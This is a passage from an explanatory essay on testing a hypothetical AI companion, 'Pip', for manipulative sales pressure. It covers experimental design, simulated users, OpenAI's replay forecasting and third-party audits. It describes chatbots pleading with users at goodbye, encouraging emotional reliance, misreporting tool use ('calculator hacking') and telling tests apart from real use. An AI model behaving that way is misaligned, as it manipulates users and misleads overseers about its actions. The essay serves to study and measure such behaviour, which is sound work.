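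A sensible precaution is to first compare two accounts that are identical in every respect the evaluator can control. Any difference between them comes from noise or hidden factors, and an effect measured in later tests has to be larger than that difference to count as real.

Testing memory requires accounts that already contain conversations. For Pip, the evaluator could write a few weeks of conversations about money worries, hobbies and a recent move, then enter them in every account, including those with memory off, so that only the stored notes differ. If the app lets users read the notes, the evaluator should save a copy before each test. Every test conversation can add new notes, so she has to delete those afterwards or use a fresh account.

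### A design with 24 cells

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether four things affect how often Pip applies pressure: memory (on or off), sponsored products (present or absent), account type (teenager, adult on the free plan, adult on the paid plan) and date (before or after an update). There are 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, or cells. In each conversation, a user turns down a purchase and says goodbye, and a grader decides whether Pip applied pressure at any point.

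The number of conversations depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p is the average of the two rates. For a rise from 2 to 5 per cent, n comes to about 590.

That doesn't mean 590 conversations in every cell. With 50 per cell, there are 1,200 conversations in total, of which 600 have memory on and 600 have it off. The same 1,200 also divide into 600 with sponsors and 600 without, and into 600 on each date. One set of conversations therefore serves all three comparisons. More specific questions cost more:

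| Question about Pip | Conversations per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Does memory matter, averaged over everything else? | 50 | 1,200 |
| Do two account types differ? | 74 | about 1,800 |
| Does pressure rise only when memory and sponsors are both present? | 155 | about 3,700 |
| Does one particular cell differ from another? | 590 | about 14,200 for all cells |

In the third row, the assumed rate is 5 per cent when Pip has both memory and a sponsor, and 2 per cent otherwise. This pattern would be worrying because it would suggest that Pip uses what it has stored about people to sell them things. The smaller design could also easily miss it. Memory would raise the rate only from 2 to 3.5 per cent when averaged over conversations with and without sponsors, and a test with 600 conversations on each side would have about a 35 per cent chance of detecting that increase. An evaluator who suspects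 a combined effect should plan for it from the start.

Some combinations may not exist. If Pip shows sponsored products to everyone on the free plan and nobody on the paid plan, half of the 24 cells are empty, and testers can't separate the effect of the sponsors from that of the plan, however many conversations they run. The operator could quickly create the missing accounts, but an outsider can only report the combined difference.

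Conversations from the same account tend to be alike, so each adds less information than an independent one would. If each account holds ten conversations and the correlation between them is 0.1, then for a factor that differs between accounts, such as memory, the effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 1,200 conversations are then worth about 630 independent ones.

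The other problem is grading error. If the grader catches 80 per cent of real cases of pressure but also flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations, true rates of 2 and 5 per cent would appear as about 4.5 and 6.9 per cent. Because the gap is smaller and the false flags add noise, the evaluator would need almost 1,600 conversations per group instead of 590. Having two people check every flagged conversation is probably cheaper than collecting the extra conversations.

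The evaluator should also choose one main comparison in advance, because testing four factors at the 5 per cent level gives up to a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Simulated users and real ones

Evaluators usually have a language model play the user, because typing 1,200 conversations by hand would be tedious. Simulation can also spare people from harm. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) used synthetic questions partly because collecting chats from people in sensitive legal situations, such as immigration cases, would expose them to additional risk.

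But simulated users differ from people in ways that matter here. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, took a standard test of customer-service assistants in which a model plays the customer, and had 451 people play the customer instead. Then they compared 31 models with these people on the same 165 tasks. For behaviours such as politeness or complaining, they scored the resemblance as

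100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the model's rate and H the human rate. If 10 per cent of people complained after an error but only 2 per cent of simulated customers did, the score would be 33.

The overall index also includes task success and satisfaction ratings. The best model at playing customers scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and changed course after an error instead of objecting, which made the assistant look more successful than it was with people. Models with better general abilities were not reliably better at playing customers.

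The choice of simulator can also affect a result more than the factor under test. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The Pip design is meant to detect an effect of 3 points, so each simulator has to appear equally often in every cell. The simulators in the study were also worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

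A user simulator can go wrong by doing things real users rarely do or by omitting things they often do. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) measured both errors in 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Combinations of simulators that behaved differently matched real users more closely than each simulator did alone.

It is hard to predict which way these errors would bias a test of manipulation. A simulated shopper who accepts Pip's first suggestion gives Pip no occasion to apply pressure, so the product looks less manipulative than it is. Yet Google DeepMind found more manipulative techniques in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with people. The practical solution is to run the same script with perhaps a hundred paid volunteers and compare the rates of manipulation. If the rates differ a lot, the simulated results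 can help find problems but can't show how common they are.

The length of a test also affects which risks it finds. Gorijavolu and colleagues found that factual questions produced stable answers and hid sycophancy that emerged over several turns. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) followed simulated users, from small children to young adults, through repeated conversations with a companion that had memory. Short tests overestimated safety because some risks appeared only after many interactions. No real children took part, so the finding is about the companions' behaviour.

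Some test conversations with Pip should therefore run to 40 or 50 messages and end with a refusal, a goodbye, a second goodbye and silence. Recording should continue for at least a day afterward in case Pip sends a notification.

### When the claim is about people

Grading Pip's replies can't show whether it leaves people lonelier or poorer. Li and colleagues advise naming a specific adverse outcome, following users over time, and checking whether any subgroup does badly even if the average result is good. They add that subgroup results can be unreliable unless researchers plan for them. For a shopping companion, sensible outcomes include how much users spend compared with what they had planned, what they return, and whether they regret their purchases a week later.

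The strongest design is a randomised experiment, like the one with sponsored books. That experiment covered a single purchase, but an operator could run one for months. Outsiders more often have to survey people who already use a product. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. It reported that sustained chatbot companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people.

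The researchers applied a statistical correction for the 63 per cent who dropped out, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why they did. Someone whose life had improved and someone in crisis might both ignore the second survey. Without random assignment, it is also possible that people turned to companions because they already had less human contact.

### Replaying real conversations before a release

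Operators have the most realistic test material, namely what their users wrote. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a way of using it, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the technical details. The method works as follows:

1. Software randomly selects user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and keeps each conversation up to that message.
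2. The new model, not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Another model grades each reply for 20 known kinds, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The rates serve as forecasts.
5. After the release, the same graders measure the rates in real traffic.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was to use OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

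| Test | Result of the replay method |
|---|---|
| Direction of change, where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for challenging prompts |
| Direction of change, all cases in that comparison | Right in 20 of 27, against 16 of 27 |
| Rates for GPT-5.4, against last period's rates | Closer in 11 of 20 categories, with no overall gain (p = 0.66) |
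| The same, where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | Closer in 8 of 11 categories |

The method did best in categories where rates changed a lot, which are the ones an operator most needs to know about. But nobody can tell before a release which categories those will be. Over all 20 categories, using the old rates as the forecast would have worked about as well.

Half of all forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, but the worst was too low by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real ChatGPT, and they expect to reduce those differences.

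The replay also missed a rise in "Emotional Reliance", one of the 20 categories, which covers replies that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation. The rate under the previous model was 12.6 per 100,000. The replay forecast a slight fall to 10.6, but the rate rose to 32.1. In a billion replies, that is about 321,000 cases instead of the forecast 106,000. This category had no set of challenging prompts, so it is not among the 13 cases behind the 92 per cent figure. One miss doesn't show that the method is generally poor at forecasting manipulation, but this result is the closest to what an evaluator of Pip would want to know.

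For GPT-5.4, too, the team made some forecasts after the model's release. They registered a first set in March 2026 and a revised set in April, after the model had come out but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later corrected errors in the comparison figures.

Replaying real conversations makes a test harder for a model to recognise. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model classified 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, the figure was 99 to 100 per cent.

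The sample left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, API traffic, OpenAI's coding tool, conversations with attachments, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The method regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted or what the model would have said next. It also doesn't measure effects on people. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Replay mainly helps with the premise about realistic conversations, which is one of the six needed to get from a model's result to a claim about a product.

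Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test with public conversations. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Tests using WildChat identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. WildChat contains general ChatGPT use, so it may be a poor guide to what people tell a companion chatbot.

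### What outsiders, regulators and operators can see

| Evidence | Outside researcher | Regulator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, screens and notifications | On test accounts | On test accounts, and in complaints | For all users |
| System prompt, filters and routing | Rarely | On request, where the law allows | Yes |
| Real conversations | From volunteers and public collections | In an investigation | Yes, within privacy rules |
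| Results of A/B tests, reasons for a release | No | In an investigation or lawsuit | Yes |
| Ability to change one part | User settings only | Seldom | Yes |

The operator can run nearly every test described here, but it also has the strongest interest in a good result. Regulators can demand records that researchers never see. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, the European Commission can order a designated platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them. But Pip's operator would be far too small to be designated, and most regulators couldn't test thousands of apps anyway. Independent researchers can choose their own targets and publish what they find, but they can't rebuild a closed product from the outside.

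Outsiders who automate their tests also run legal risks. Gorijavolu and colleagues list terms of service, rate limits, bot detection and CAPTCHAs as obstacles. Citing earlier work on web scraping, they note that courts and lawyers generally treat a breach of terms as a civil contract matter. A platform can still close the accounts, block the researchers' network, send a legal threat or sue. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. Testers of teenage safeguards have to create accounts with a false age, which may also break the platform's rules. The law varies by country, so evaluators should get legal advice before they start.

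The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who follow certain rules will not face penalties for testing in good faith. Gorijavolu and colleagues want platforms to allow tests at scale under conditions such as rate limits, activity logs and privacy safeguards. They also want companies to disclose which kinds of user information can influence an answer. Companies could do this without revealing their algorithms, and this disclosure would have removed one of the main obstacles to the researchers' study.

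### Third-party audits

An independent auditor with access to company records could see what the operator sees and, as an outsider, be freer to report bad news. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for companies that develop the most capable models. The auditors would use confidential information, which they promise to protect, to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

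The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Higher levels give auditors more access and require fewer assumptions, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all such developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

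Several parts of this plan suit products well. Its list of risks includes emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm. According to the plan, companies' own policies cover these risks only partly, and two laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not cover them at all. The plan also calls for auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions, because testing one component can give a false picture. Such an auditor could have asked why OpenAI gave more weight to its A/B test than to its testers' doubts in April 2025.

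But the plan excludes companies that only build on other firms' models, so it would not cover Pip's operator. Brundage and colleagues argue that improving a model helps every product built on it, and that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. The second argument is reasonable for dangers hidden in the model, such as a capability that only certain prompts reveal, but less convincing for a claim about how often Pip pleads when users say goodbye, since an evaluator can count those pleas without an audit of the model. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits of developers need to be combined with assessments of particular deployments.

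Another difficulty is that companies normally pay their own auditors, and the collapse of Enron showed what can happen when an auditor depends on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors. These measures would help with Pip too, but a small operator is unlikely to pay for all of them.

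### Is product testing too expensive, and soon out of date?

The 24-cell design is very little work for a company that already compares versions of its app on thousands of users, though it is a lot for a volunteer. With 12 messages per conversation, it takes 14,400 messages. At the maximum pace Wang and colleagues set themselves, sending these would take 12 days of continuous running, and reading every conversation at three minutes each would take another 60 hours. The company already has the random groups and the recordings, so the main extra work is grading the recordings for pressure as well as for retention.

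Evaluators with less money can ask a narrower question. Singapore AISI recommends starting with a small, focused sample and expanding it if problems appear. For Pip, testing 299 goodbyes on one account type would be enough to support a claim about pleading on that type. An app that only recommends recipes and has no memory or advertising might need little more than a walk-through.

A stronger objection is that a silent update can make any test result out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses "version drift" for a change in how a provider delivers the same model, and "product drift" for the replacement or removal of the model behind an unchanged name.

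Behaviour can vary even without a new model. In OpenAI's data, the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than they changed with the next model, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that every chatbot's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Each "date" in the Pip design should therefore be a week of testing. Otherwise the evaluator could mistake one unusual day for the effect of an update.

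Test results can go out of date, which is a reason to attach conditions to them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically if an assumption no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep assessments with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between. Abraham and Bucknall point to recent techniques for efficiently detecting unannounced updates from a model's outputs alone.

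A small repeated test can show when a larger one is needed. Suppose an evaluator runs the same 100 conversations with Pip every week and raises an alarm if seven or more contain pressure. If the true rate stays at 2 per cent, false alarms will occur less than once every 200 weeks on average. If an update raises the rate to 10 per cent, there is about an 88 per cent chance of an alarm in the first week. The weekly test would usually miss a rise to 5 per cent in any single week, so the full test is still useful after announced updates.

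Repeating exactly the same test can also miss a problem that has moved to another part of the product. *Auditing a Moving Target* cites research on ride-sharing apps, which had changed what drivers could see before accepting a passenger. Discrimination disappeared from the request stage, where earlier studies had found it, but appeared in cancellations after drivers had accepted. If Pip stops pleading when users say goodbye, the next test should look closely at its notifications.

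### Reporting what the test left out

A usable report on Pip would state the result and its limits. For example, the evaluator might find pressure in 24 of 600 conversations with memory on and 12 of 600 with it off, a difference of 2 percentage points. If the conversations were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points. She would also report the app version, the two weeks of testing, the account types, the simulator and the grader's error rates.

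In the list of omissions, the testers might report that all conversations were in English and in text, that no account was older than six weeks, that a model played the user in all but 100 conversations, and that nobody outside the company saw the system prompt. They would add that they did not measure what people bought or how they felt afterwards. A parent deciding whether to let a 14-year-old talk to Pip every evening would learn from this list that nobody had yet tested a year of nightly use.
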